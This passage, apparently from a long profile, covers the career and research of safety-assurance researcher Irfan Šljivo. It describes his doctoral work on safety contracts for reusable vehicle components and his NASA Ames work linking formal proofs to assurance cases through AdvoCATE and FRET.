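# Irfan Šljivo: safety assurance research from Mälardalen University to NASA Ames

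## Education, the move to NASA Ames, and what safety assurance is

Irfan Šljivo (Irfan Sljivo in English-language publications) is a computer scientist from Bosnia and Herzegovina who works on safety assurance, which means showing by argument and evidence that a system whose failure could kill people is safe enough to use. He received his doctorate from Mälardalen University in Västerås, Sweden, in 2018 and moved to NASA's Ames Research Center in California in 2019. In *Irfan Sljivo*, a first-person profile in the Bosnian academic directory Akademski imenik, he describes himself as a computer scientist in the Robust Software Engineering Group at Ames, with a focus on space, avionics and cars. He is employed by KBR, an American contractor, rather than by NASA.

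### Sarajevo and Västerås

Published accounts of the Sarajevo degree don't quite match. The Bosnian news site Klix, in Klix.ba's *Od BiH do NASA-e* (2026), an interview from June 2026, has Šljivo finishing a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Sarajevo. Seven years earlier a news item from his Swedish university, Mälardalen University's *NASA recruits from MDH*, had him taking a master's in software engineering and artificial intelligence. (MDH is the university's old abbreviation.)

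The thesis subjects he lists on Akademski imenik are strong evidence that both his degrees were in computing. His bachelor's thesis was on the assignment problem, a classic operations research problem that involves, for example, matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. His master's thesis was on using several neural networks together to recognise voices. The "electrical engineering" label evidently comes from the faculty's name, since his old Mälardalen University staff page, *Irfan Sljivo (not working at IDT anymore)*, lists a bachelor's in computer science from the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, followed by a master's in artificial intelligence in 2011. Only the 2019 news item mentions software engineering.

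He spent an exchange semester at Mälardalen during his master's. After graduating, he returned there as a doctoral student and switched to safety-critical systems. *Facilitating Reuse of Certification Artefacts Using Safety Contracts*, which sets out his research plan, gives May 2012 as the start and June 2017 as the expected defence, with Hans Hansson as main advisor and Jan Carlson and Barbara Gallina as co-advisors. He completed a licentiate (a Swedish degree partway to the doctorate) in 2015 and defended his doctorate in 2018, about a year later than planned. Both theses were about reusing safety evidence along with the software component it belongs to.

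Most of this happened inside one project, SYNOPSIS (Safety Analysis for Predictable Software Intensive Systems), which ran from September 2011 to August 2016, according to Mälardalen University's *SYNOPSIS*. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research paid for Šljivo's part in it, and more money came from the EU and Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, through a second project, SafeCer. SYNOPSIS aimed for "composable" certification, which roughly means that engineers do the safety work on a software component once, in a form they can combine with the safety work on other components, instead of starting over for each new vehicle. The project's planners hoped this would open a market for ready-to-certify components across heavy vehicles, construction equipment, avionics and rail. Funding ended two years before Šljivo finished his doctorate, but the project's publication list, on Mälardalen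 University's *SYNOPSIS Safety Analysis for Predictable Software Intensive Systems*, includes his 2018 thesis. In 2019 he said he had learned basically everything he knew about safety in embedded systems, meaning computers built into machines, at Mälardalen and through SYNOPSIS.

From 2014 to 2019 he also taught part of the university's course on safety-critical systems. He ran the project half, which had a new assignment each year developed with industrial partners, and gave the lectures on hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could do harm.

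Šljivo already knew people at Ames when he joined in the summer of 2019. He was one of the local organisers of SAFECOMP, the main European conference on computer safety, when it was held in Västerås in 2018. The programme in Mälardalen University's *37th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, & Security* lists him as chair of the opening keynote and Ewen Denney, of the Ames group, as chair of the next session. The System Safety mailing list's *ASSURE 2019*, a call for papers for a workshop on assurance cases, lists the organisers as Denney, his Ames colleague Ganesh Pai, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, and Šljivo, who was still at Mälardalen. Nobody has said publicly that these contacts led to the job.

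### Working at NASA for someone else

Ames gets much of its computing research through a support contract. NASA pays a company, which hires researchers to work at the centre in NASA's own groups. The phrase "NASA recruits from MDH" leaves out this step. When NASA announced the current contract, it described the contractor's job as supplying resources and technical expertise to the Intelligent Systems Division, which includes Šljivo's group. Much of the work is on cost-plus-fixed-fee terms, meaning that NASA covers the cost of the research and adds a set fee. The contract had a ceiling of $400 million, with a two-year base period and three two-year options.

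The group's NASA web page lists 37 members, including Šljivo, without identifying their employers, so the arrangement is hard to see from outside. KBR describes another member, Ignacio López-Francos, as both its AI research lead and a member of the NASA division. López-Francos has also won a NASA Ames Honor Award in the category for contractor employees.

The split appears in research papers. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), by Šljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, gives the affiliation of five of its six authors, starting with Šljivo, as "NASA Ames Research Center/KBR". According to a rights notice on the first page, employees of KBR Wyle Services wrote the paper under contract 80ARC020D0010, and the US government keeps a paid-up licence to copy and distribute it. The federal contract database HigherGov lists that contract as ISRDS-3, awarded in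 February 2020. NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division Contractors* names KBR Wyle Services as the prime contractor, with eleven partner organisations.

Šljivo probably joined Stinger Ghaffarian Technologies (SGT) in 2019, when KBR already owned it, though no document from that year explicitly names his employer. This contract didn't exist yet, but SGT held the earlier version, which it won in 2008 and kept in 2014, as reported in Washington Technology's *NASA taps incumbent KBR for $400M research support contract* (2020). KBR (2018) announced in February of that year that it was buying SGT, and the sale was completed in 2018. The SGT name remained in use after the sale. The ASSURE 2019 call still listed Denney and Pai at "SGT / NASA Ames", and NASA awarded the 2020 contract to SGT as "a KBRwyle business unit". By September 2020, NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020)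 listed both with KBR Wyle Services.

### Why he went

Before leaving Sweden, Šljivo gave two reasons for moving to NASA Ames. He told the university that "NASA is the place to be" for anyone who wants to be near the most complex and advanced research on safety-critical systems. He also expected to take part in implementation at Ames "and see the final product", whereas academics build tools and techniques that others may or may not use in a product.

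In the 2026 interview, he told Klix.ba that people often asked why he moved to America and that his answer was always NASA, because nothing else would have been worth the move. He called Bosnia and Herzegovina the foundation of his career but said it has no developed industry of this kind. Sweden was the springboard, because he could work there on projects for cars, trucks and satellites during his doctorate. He also said that where people come from matters little at NASA. Few people on the teams around him are American, and he mentioned a French group head and senior colleagues from Scotland, Romania and Greece.

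Šljivo's wish to see tools in use was on record before he started the job, which is a reason not to discount the interview as hindsight. The wish seems to have come true, though not right away. He told Klix that he began at NASA as a researcher, building tools for proving safety mathematically, and only later moved to actual missions, currently the Starling satellites.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

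A safety-critical system can harm people or cause major damage to property or the environment if it fails. Cars, aircraft and spacecraft are common examples, and their safety is hard to vouch for today largely because of their software. In his doctoral plan, Šljivo cited a figure of 70 to 100 embedded computers in a modern car, running up to 100 million lines of code. Most safety-critical systems must be certified against a safety standard for their industry. In the same plan, he cited estimates that certification accounts for 25 to 75 percent of development costs, and that producing the verification material alone costs up to $1,000 per line of code for highly critical applications.

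Some of that money pays for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a stated setting. If the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call it a safety case. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist Rushby (2015) divides an assurance case into three elements: a claim, evidence about how people designed, built and tested the system, and an argument that this evidence is enough to establish the claim. Each step of the argument supports one claim with evidence, smaller claims, or both.

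An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a manufacturer has to show that the doors of a new train never open while the train is moving. The doors open when a small computer, the door controller, sends a command, and the controller decides by looking at a speed signal. Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a differently shaped box for each kind of statement:

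| GSN element | Shape | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (top claim) | Rectangle | The doors do not open while the train is moving |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | This model of train, in passenger service |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about the controller's decision and the signal it relies on |
| Goal (supporting claim A) | Rectangle | The controller never sends "open" while the speed signal is above zero |
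| Solution (evidence for A) | Circle | An exhaustive check of the controller's program |
| Goal (supporting claim B) | Rectangle | The speed signal is above zero whenever the train is moving |
| Solution (evidence for B) | Circle | Records of track tests, and an analysis of how the speed sensors can fail |

In GSN, which comes from the University of York, arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. The main alternative, Claims-Argument-Evidence, comes from the British firm Adelard and looks much the same but uses different shapes and reverses the arrows. Rushby thinks the two differ mainly in emphasis, since people who use Adelard's notation tend to write out at length why a step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram.

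In the example, the evidence for claim A is much stronger than the evidence for claim B. Claim A rests on formal verification, which is a mathematical proof or exhaustive check that a program has a stated property. If the check succeeds, the controller's program has that property in every case. Claim B rests on a finite number of test runs and someone's list of ways a sensor can fail. But the proof of A does little to show the doors are safe if B is false, because a correct controller will still open them at full speed if a broken sensor reads zero.

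The argument also has a gap. A and B together show that the controller never *sends* the command while the train is moving, but not that the doors stay shut without a command. A worn lock could let one slide open, so the case needs a third claim, about the locks. A reviewer could miss this gap in a binder of test reports, which don't have to be linked to each other, but has a fair chance of catching it on a one-page diagram.

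### Why regulators ask for the argument

According to Rushby, assurance began with accidents. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, industries adopted practices to stop it happening again, and assurance meant documenting that everyone had followed those practices. This approach works well for building codes but is much less useful for a system that can fail in ways nobody has seen.

Later standards focus on what developers must achieve and leave them more choice in how to achieve it. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. It also permits alternative methods if the developer explains why they meet the objectives. But DO-178C does not explicitly state the rationale for its own methods, as an assurance case would, so a developer with a better technique has nothing to compare it against.

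Rushby grants that the older approach works. When he was writing, in 2015, no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software in the sense DO-178C covers, though some had been traced to faulty requirements that the software then carried out. But this record gives a regulator little evidence about a different kind of system, such as a drone, or about a new way of checking code. In those cases, someone has to spell out the reasoning.

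Regulators in several industries have come to accept this. NASA's 2015 workshop announcement, *ASSURE 2015*, lists standards and guidance that recommend or require assurance cases for software-intensive systems, including a British defence standard, the American aviation regulator's guidance on approving unmanned aircraft, and ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. By 2020, NASA also listed offshore oil and gas companies, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the places where safety cases were becoming more common.

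An assurance case is still not a proof. To guarantee safety, engineers would have to think of every circumstance a system will meet and everything that could go wrong in it, and they have limited time and money. Rushby's answer is to spend in proportion to the risk. Šljivo told Klix about the uncomfortable side of this, which is that somebody has to put numbers on risk and on the value of a human life to determine how much to invest in safety.

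Judging the finished argument is hard too. Rushby finds no generally agreed method for weighing an argument whose steps are strong but not conclusive, and he worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a conclusion one already holds. He is also unhappy with the notations. The case for a large system is too much for one person to write, and a claim that one team has established may hold only under assumptions that another team never reads. Rushby wants authors to state those assumptions where they make the claim, and wants a person or a tool to check them wherever another part of the case relies on the claim. GSN has boxes for assumptions and context, but in 2015 their exact meaning was still unsettled, and no tool checked the assumptions.

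## Doctoral research: building safety arguments from component contracts

Unchecked assumptions are especially dangerous when software moves from one product to another. In his licentiate thesis, *Facilitating Reuse of Safety Case Artefacts Using Safety Contracts*, Šljivo (2015) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose crash cost billions. The rocket crashed because of a software component that its builders had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked safely.

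Code is easy to reuse in a new product, but its safety argument and evidence usually aren't, because safety is a property of the whole system. A component that is harmless in one machine can help cause an accident in another. In his doctoral thesis, *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, Šljivo (2018) describes companies that reuse components across products but not the accompanying safety evidence.

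He proposed describing each component with safety contracts, attaching the evidence to those contracts, and using software to determine which contracts apply in the new product. He had been working on this approach since 2013, two years before Rushby called for a similar check on assumptions.

### Strong and weak contracts

A contract is a pair (A, G). The component guarantees G about its own behaviour if its surroundings satisfy the assumptions A. Bertrand Meyer's "Design by Contract" had popularised a similar idea in ordinary programming.

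The thesis's main industrial example is the arm of a wheel loader, based on a demonstrator from Volvo Construction Equipment. When the driver presses a button, a software component moves the arm to a stored position. This component could contribute to two hazards. The arm could move unintentionally, endangering anyone nearby, or a high-pressure hydraulic leak could spray a flammable mist of oil. One of the component's contracts assumes that the manufacturer has set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h for automatic positioning. If that assumption holds, the contract guarantees that the component switches itself off whenever the loader exceeds the limit.

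The formal version uses traces, where a trace is the part of a component's execution that is visible from outside. ⟦A⟧ is the set of traces in which the assumptions A are true. An environment E, meaning the component's surroundings, is also a set of traces. It is correct for the contract if E ⊆ ⟦A⟧, that is, if no behavior of the environment breaks the assumptions.

The difficulty is that a reusable component may need different things in different machines. If the arm's stored position never changes, for example, the component can check it internally. If the driver can change it, the component has to rely on other parts of the loader for an accurate value. Šljivo therefore divides a component's contracts into strong ones, whose assumptions must hold wherever anyone uses the component, and weak ones, whose assumptions need to hold only in some places. For a component S with strong contracts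 ξS(S) and weak contracts ξW(S), an environment E is correct if:

∀(A, G) ∈ ξS(S): E ⊆ ⟦A⟧

Writing 𝓔(S) for the set of all correct environments, he adds a condition on the weak contracts:

∀(A, G) ∈ ξW(S): ∃E ∈ 𝓔(S) such that E ⊆ ⟦A⟧

The second formula rules out weak contracts that could never apply, such as one that contradicts a strong contract.

OCRA, the program Šljivo uses to check whether the contracts of a system's parts together satisfy the contract of the whole, treats every contract as strong, so the check fails when two weak contracts have incompatible assumptions. One way around this is to replace each weak contract (A, G) with (true, A ⇒ G), which makes no assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees G only if A holds. The check can then run, but it doesn't show which weak contracts apply, and so which evidence belongs in the safety case. To find that out, the software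 has to test each weak contract's assumptions against the new system and keep only the contracts whose assumptions hold.

### From failure analysis to contract

Šljivo derives many of the contracts from an existing method called Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC). An analyst studies each component on its own and writes rules linking failures on its inputs to failures on its outputs. A signal can go missing, arrive when it shouldn't, come early or late, or carry a value that is obviously or subtly wrong. The component might pass the failure on, turn it into another kind, stop it, or create a new one. Software then combines the rules to calculate how failures spread through the whole system.

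If a rule describes how the component stops a failure, Šljivo turns it into a strong contract with no assumptions. For example, if the ground-speed signal is missing, the arm-positioning component switches off and sends no faulty command.

Inverting a rule that describes how a failure passes through a component gives a weak contract. For example, an obviously wrong value from the arm's angle sensor or in the stored position can lead to an obviously wrong movement command. The contract therefore assumes that neither input has such an error and guarantees that the command won't have one.

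Šljivo also writes a strong contract listing the failures that the analyst considered for each input. He added this contract after trying the method on the wheel loader. An earlier, simpler example had relied on the component and system analysts considering the same failures, which proved hard to achieve in a realistic case. The arm-positioning component has five inputs, and even with the few failures considered for each, there are 768 combinations of failing and working inputs, so analysts inevitably skip some. With the extra contract, a failure the analyst did not consider shows up as a broken assumption when the component moves to a new machine, and the engineers know they have to redo that part of the analysis.

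One version of the loader has two angle sensors and a monitor that compares them. If both readings are faulty, the monitor sends nothing, and the positioning component can handle a missing signal safely. Combining the rules showed that wrong values would not reach the arm's final movement command. But the controller could still send a command at the wrong moment unless other parts of the loader prevented certain failures, so this condition became a weak contract for the controller as a whole.

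### From contract to argument

Checking contracts against each other verifies only a model of the system. It doesn't show that the real component behaves as its contract specifies, or that the contract itself is correct. Šljivo's generated arguments are meant to cover both points.

He wrote two templates for these arguments. The first is for arguing that a component meets a safety requirement because its contracts express the requirement correctly and there is good reason to believe them. The second is for arguing that a single contract should be believed, and has up to three branches: the contract is sufficiently complete, its assumptions hold, and the contracts of any subcomponents together imply it.

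Take the weak contract about where the arm stops. It assumes an angle sensor accurate to 0.02 radians, hydraulics accurate to 0.01 radians and a correct stored position. If the component's own command is accurate to 0.01 radians, the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about two degrees) of its target. The program generates the argument in these steps:

1. It creates a top claim that the contract "is satisfied with sufficient confidence" and attaches a plain-English description.
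2. For each assumption, it creates a smaller claim and links it to the contract elsewhere in the loader that guarantees it, such as the angle sensor's own accuracy contract.
3. For the completeness branch, it adds the attached evidence, in this case the failure analysis and the results of unit tests (tests of the component by itself).
4. If engineers have divided the component into smaller parts with contracts of their own, it links to the arguments for those contracts.

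Šljivo built this into the software platform of AMASS, an EU-backed research project. Engineers model the system and its contracts in the program CHESS, which sends the contracts to OCRA and records the results. A plugin then generates the argument fragments and stores them for engineers to open in OpenCert, an assurance-case editor. The automatic test of which weak contracts apply works only for contracts with discrete time and no continuous variables.

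He calls the result a skeleton that a safety engineer still has to adapt and complete. Critics of automation worry that generating arguments removes the critical thinking that makes them worth having. Šljivo replies that some of that thinking moves to the engineer who writes the contracts, and the safety engineer then reviews it. This seems right, but it makes the review very important. In the wheel loader's arguments, the evidence that the contracts express the requirements correctly is an inspection report, which depends on a person's judgement.

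### One component in two wheel loaders

Under the car standard ISO 26262, a component like this is called a Safety Element out of Context. Its developers follow the standard without a particular vehicle in mind, so they have to assume what the vehicle will require. Whoever later builds the component into a vehicle must check those assumptions. According to Šljivo, the standard gives little detail about how to do this.

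He fits contracts into the process in three phases. Before development, engineers draft contracts to match the assumed safety requirements. During development and testing, they replace target values with actual ones and attach evidence. When the component goes into a real system, they check the contracts and generate the arguments.

One of the thesis's case studies takes the arm-positioning component through all this and puts it into two loaders. The giant loader works on closed construction sites and takes about ten seconds to raise its arm fully. The small loader often works outside construction sites and takes about five. The component has six contracts:

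| Kind | Assumption | Guarantee | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The speed limit for automatic positioning is at most 20 km/h | Switches off above the limit | Applies | Applies |
| Strong | The control lever's signal is in its valid range | Switches off if another input is out of range or the driver moves the lever | Applies | Applies |
| Strong | The timer is set slightly above the arm's full raising time | Switches off if a movement takes too long | Applies | Applies |
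| Weak | The angle sensor and stored position have no value errors | The movement command has no value errors | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Weak | No false start request and no missing lever signal | No unintended movement command | Applies | Applies |
| Weak | The sensor, hydraulics and stored position are accurate enough | The arm stops within 0.04 radians of its target | Does not apply | Applies |

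In the last row, the accuracy contract applies to the small loader because it has a better angle sensor and a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position, so the contract's evidence goes into the argument. The giant loader doesn't meet the contract's assumptions, but it works in a controlled area on jobs that need little precision, so accuracy there affects quality rather than safety.

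The small loader's argument covers all six of the component's safety requirements, and the giant loader's covers four. One of the two missing requirements is to switch off if a movement takes too long. Šljivo doesn't explain this omission, though the matching strong contract still appears elsewhere in the argument.

The case study was a feasibility test of whether contracts could identify which safety information matters in each machine, and Šljivo concludes that they can. He had no access to the loaders' actual code and worked from specifications and descriptions. He and his industrial partners also defined the component and both target machines at the same time, which made the assumptions more likely to fit. He acknowledges this and says they might not fit as well in practice.

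The second case study, on failure analysis, has the same limitation about code, so he couldn't fully establish that the failure rules were correct and complete. In its version of the small loader, two sensors and a monitor ensure that the positioning component gets no wrong angle values, whereas according to the first study, ruling out such errors would be too expensive.

The main aim of the research was to reduce the cost of certification, but neither study measured hours, money or mistakes, so the thesis does not show whether its approach achieves this.

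### What a contract leaves out

Patrick Graydon of Mälardalen and Iain Bate, who worked at both Mälardalen and the University of York, had doubts about how much a safety contract could do. SYNOPSIS and SafeCer, the projects that funded Šljivo, also funded them.

Graydon and Bate (2014), in *On the Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, pointed out that some evidence is no longer valid on a new machine. Engineers often recompile reused source code for a different processor. A compiler fault or wrong setting could introduce a new error, so they have to rerun the tests. Timing is even more sensitive to such changes. One example contract guarantees that a function will finish within one millisecond, but only with a named version of a compiler, a named processor at a particular clock speed, no caches and no interruptions. They label this contract "Informative only". They suggest that a reusable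 component's contracts should make guarantees about the test plan, such as which requirements it covers, because the plan can stay the same even when the tests have to be rerun.

Graydon and Bate's longer paper, *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, raises a more serious problem for the whole idea, because someone writing contracts for a component without knowing the vehicle can only guess which properties will matter. The paper uses the example of software that estimates how much fuel a truck has left. The software has no mass or energy, so it can't hurt anyone directly. It becomes a safety concern only because a driver who trusts a wrong reading could run out of fuel, and a heavy vehicle that loses engine power can be hard to control.

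Graydon and Bate also argue that nobody can list all of a component's assumptions. Developers can't reliably think of everything their software depends on, and no proof can show that a formal model hasn't oversimplified the world. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a component is safe in a new system just because all the stated assumptions hold. They don't reject reuse, but they insist on a fresh safety analysis of each new system.

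In 2015 Šljivo, Omar Jaradat, Bate and Graydon published *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*. They acknowledge in the abstract that contracts will inevitably be incomplete, and try to reduce this problem with safety kernels, small parts of a system that enforce safety rules whatever the rest of the software does. With kernels, engineers can write fewer, more abstract contracts and check them more rigorously.

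According to the authorship notes in Šljivo's thesis, he contributed a way to derive contracts from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. He also contributed a way to check that the contracts cover the whole tree. The paper applied both to a vehicle's braking system. Jaradat, a fellow doctoral student, built the safety argument before and after a change to the system and linked its claims to the contracts, so that engineers could trace what the change affected. Šljivo names himself, Jaradat and Bate as the main drivers of the work, but doesn't say what Bate or Graydon contributed.

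The paper partly answers the doubts. With fewer contracts, there are fewer places where a missing assumption could go unnoticed, and checking the contracts against a fault tree will catch some omissions. But people draw fault trees too, and a cause missing from the tree will also be missing from contracts that pass the check. A fault tree also starts from a dangerous event in a particular system, so it suits the analysis in context that Graydon and Bate demand better than it suits preparing a component's safety case in advance. Kernels also don't solve the problem of test results that become invalid when engineers recompile the code.

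In his doctoral thesis, Šljivo asks only that a contract be "sufficiently complete", meaning there is an acceptably low chance that something missing from it would make it invalid. Each generated argument has to give evidence for this, and engineers can mark a contract as needing more support. He also says that a contract based on test results should list the test conditions among its assumptions.

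The wheel loader's contracts don't follow this advice. The speed-limit contract cites unit tests as evidence, but its only assumption is about the value of the limit. If a new loader had a different processor, the contract would still pass the check and the old test results would go into the new argument. Graydon and Bate had warned about this mistake. Engineers could prevent it by adding the processor and compiler to the assumptions, but they would have to think of doing so themselves.

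### Who contributed what

Šljivo describes himself as the main contributor to nearly all the papers behind the thesis, working under his co-authors' supervision. He says he drove the work on the first paper, in 2013, under "strong supervision". His advisors, Hansson, Carlson and Gallina, co-authored most of the papers, but he doesn't specify in his notes what each of them contributed.

Other publications suggest what the co-advisors contributed. Carlson was first author of SafeCer's 2012 software component model, which Graydon and Bate cite when describing the project's plans for contracts. Gallina had proposed ways to reuse safety work within a family of similar products, and led a 2012 paper with Šljivo and Jaradat on reusing parts of the development process. Šljivo's contracts are also meant for components reused outside a single product family.

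Stefano Puri helped model the example systems in CHESS and run the failure analysis there. He also implemented some of the results in the program. Šljivo wrote the automatic links from CHESS to OCRA and OpenCert.

### Platoons and ethics

In 2017 Šljivo, Gallina and Bernhard Kaiser extended the contracts to platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The designers of one vehicle don't know which others will join it, and the radio link or another vehicle can fail at any time. Switching the system off on a motorway would also be dangerous. The paper describes a series of fallback modes, each less desirable than the one before but still acceptable, and uses contracts to specify what must hold in each.

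In work related to SafeCOP, a European project with 28 partners and a budget of about €11 million, Šljivo and his colleagues proposed a "runtime manager". This program would run in each vehicle, check contracts on the road, collect evidence about them and trigger a fallback mode if necessary. In his thesis, Šljivo described the early results as promising but said the idea still needed testing in more complex cases.

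Šljivo applied assurance cases to ethics in another 2017 paper, written with Elena Lisova and Sara Afshar. It proposes an "ethics assurance case" for technological services, to show that individual users have been told about every ethically difficult decision the provider might make or enable. The paper includes a framework for finding, sorting and documenting these decisions, and illustrates it with an example. Because the case's top claim is about informing users, a provider could satisfy it and still make bad decisions.

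## Work with the AdvoCATE group: putting formal proofs into assurance cases

When Šljivo arrived at Ames in 2019, his new colleagues Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai had already developed AdvoCATE, the Assurance Case Automation Toolset, a program for building assurance cases. They developed it partly because they had written safety cases themselves and found them, as Denney told NASA in 2020, "a lot of work". Both belong to the Robust Software Engineering group, which aims to make NASA's mission software more reliable and its software engineers more productive. The group's NASA web page, *Robust Software Engineering*, lists projects on requirements, testing, code analysis, AI and safety.

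Šljivo joined the work on AdvoCATE after others had started it. *Advocate*, a tool listing from Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, names ten contributors, including Denney, Pai and their colleague Jonathan Menzies but not Šljivo. Brat's slides *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, which summarise a later NASA project, list him with Denney and Pai as an AdvoCATE researcher.

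### How AdvoCATE builds a case

Denney and Pai write in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that with most earlier tools, people had to connect evidence to claims by hand and reuse standard pieces of argument by copying and pasting. AdvoCATE stores the hazards, requirements and evidence as linked data, so it can generate part of the argument from them.

Engineers begin by describing what the system does, what its parts are and where it will operate. They then fill in a hazard log, a table that lists each hazard's causes, effects, severity, likelihood and controls, and the risk that remains with those controls in place.

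AdvoCATE uses the log to draw bow-tie diagrams, which have a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to stop a cause from leading to the event, and barriers on the right limit the harm if the event happens. The same event can be a cause in one diagram and a consequence in another, so the diagrams link together to show everything that protects the system.

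The diagrams also support a calculation, which Denney (2024), in *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, outlines. Each barrier has an "integrity" r, the probability that it works when needed. If a cause occurs with probability p and has to get past n barriers, the probability that it leads to the event is:

q = p × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If either of two independent causes, with probabilities q₁ and q₂, can lead to an event, the event's probability is q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂. Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting the cases in which both causes occur. Suppose a drone loses its radio link on one flight in 100 and has two independent barriers that work 90 and 99 percent of the time. The probability that the link is lost and both barriers fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one flight in 100,000.

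This result depends on the barriers failing independently. If both run off the same battery, and the first always fails when the second does, the true figure is one flight in 10,000. Denney's slides state this assumption and include it among the things an assurance case should justify, which is a good reason to provide more than the diagram.

The last step is to build the argument in GSN. In one of Denney's examples, a drone flies along a corridor under ground surveillance. The main claim is that this surveillance is good enough to keep the drone away from intruding aircraft. One branch covers the equipment, including transponders that report altitude, and another covers the procedures, such as radio calls to air traffic control.

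Denney and Pai had used AdvoCATE on real drone operations before Šljivo arrived. Denney's slides list safety cases for flights beyond the operator's sight in Alaska, California and Nevada, and record approvals by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Brat lists Boeing, the FAA and DARPA among the organisations that have adopted the tool, though the slides don't describe how each one used it.

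### What FRET adds

A proof needs a requirement in mathematical form, but engineers usually write requirements in ordinary English. With FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish, and the tool converts each sentence into a logical formula, with a diagram and a written explanation of what it means. Anastasia Mavridou, one of Šljivo's co-authors, is NASA's contact for the tool.

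A FRETish sentence has up to six fields: the scope (such as a particular operating mode), the condition that triggers the requirement, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

Take a robot that should select its charging station as its next destination whenever its recharge flag is set to true. In FRETish, with GRA standing for the component that chooses destinations, this becomes "if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition". FRET turns it into:

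H((recharge ∧ (Y(¬recharge) ∨ FTP)) ⇒ (goal = chargePosition))

H means "at every moment so far", Y means "at the previous moment", and FTP is true only at the first moment. So the formula requires the robot to choose the charger at the moment the flag turns on. If the robot chooses something else one step later, while the flag is still on, it hasn't broken this requirement. The English sentence could easily mean something stronger, and it's much better to find this out before spending days on a proof.

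### The inspection rover

The robot comes from *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Šljivo's first published study with his NASA colleagues. Hamza Bourbouh, Marie Farrell, Mavridou, Šljivo, Guillaume Brat, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher wanted to see whether an assurance case could bring together results from several verification tools that don't share a language. People usually connect such tools by writing translators between them, which is difficult and sometimes impossible.

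They invented the rover for the purpose. It explores a square indoor grid of known size, visits every spot that is hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. An infrared sensor finds the hot spots, and a vision system finds the obstacles. One software agent picks the hottest unvisited spot as the next destination, a planner works out routes to it, and another agent picks the shortest.

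Four specialists did most of the work, one each in safety, requirements, modelling and robotics. The paper doesn't match names to roles, but Šljivo was almost certainly the safety expert, given his background and those of his co-authors. The safety expert did the hazard analysis, defined the safety requirements and did most of the work on the final argument.

The analysis found 25 hazards. The two at the top were losing the rover and finishing the inspection before visiting every hot spot. Running out of battery and hitting an obstacle could both cause the first. This led to three requirements for the whole system:

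- R1: the battery must never run out.
- R2: the rover must never hit an obstacle.
- R3: the rover must get to every heat point that it can reach.

With the more detailed requirements for individual components, there were 28. The team wrote them all in FRETish, but seven needed statements about "every" heat point or "every" route. FRET couldn't express these directly, so the team used placeholders and filled them in later.

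The hazard analysis also led the team to change the design. They fixed the charging station's position in advance so that the rover could always estimate whether it had enough power to return. They also added a component to check that the map made sense, for example that no obstacle was on top of the charger.

Three tools handled the proofs. CoCoSim translates a design from Simulink, a common engineering modelling program, into a language that Kind2 can analyse. Kind2, a model checker, then checks automatically whether the model can ever break a stated property. Event-B is a method for modelling software with set theory, and its supporting software generates the statements to be proved and proves many of them automatically.

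The system-level checks used contracts, as Šljivo's doctoral work had. The team considered OCRA, the tool he had used in his thesis, but it wasn't expressive enough for the rover, so they used Kind2 instead.

| What the team tried to prove | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the battery never runs out | CoCoSim with Kind2 | Proved in under 20 seconds |
| R2: the rover never hits an obstacle | CoCoSim with Kind2 | Not proved |
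| R3: the rover visits every reachable heat point | CoCoSim with Kind2 | Proved in minutes for a 3×3 grid and in hours for 4×4; larger grids timed out |
| The goal-choosing agent meets its own requirements | Kind2 | Most properties proved in under a second, some only for particular grid sizes |
| The planner meets six requirements, including routes free of obstacles and choosing the shortest | Event-B | Proved |

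R3 was hard to check because the rover's movements and its choice of the next destination form a loop, which Kind2 had to follow through many steps. Enlarging the grid from 9 squares to 16 increased the checking time from minutes to hours, and checks on larger grids didn't finish even after several days. The team avoided this problem in Event-B by describing a general planner without listing particular obstacles or heat points, so the proofs didn't have to work through every possible map.

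Bourbouh and colleagues present this as a case of one tool succeeding where another timed out, which is true of only some properties. The six planner requirements they list for Event-B don't include R3 itself, so the study did not show that the rover would visit every heat point on a 5×5 grid.

R2 failed for a different reason. Avoiding collisions depends on the vision system, and the team had no CoCoSim model of it. They could prove the planner wouldn't choose a route through an obstacle the rover knew about, but that proof doesn't cover obstacles the cameras miss.

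Even for R1, the clearest success, the proof shows only that the battery won't run out if two components, the battery monitor and the interface to the hardware, behave as their contracts specify. The component-level checks in the paper cover the planner and the goal-choosing agent instead, so someone still has to show that the battery monitor and the hardware interface meet their contracts.

### Getting the proofs into the argument

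AdvoCATE generated the skeleton of the rover's safety case from the hazards, mitigations, requirements and evidence. For each system-level requirement proved with CoCoSim, the team then added an argument with four supporting claims. For the battery, these were roughly:

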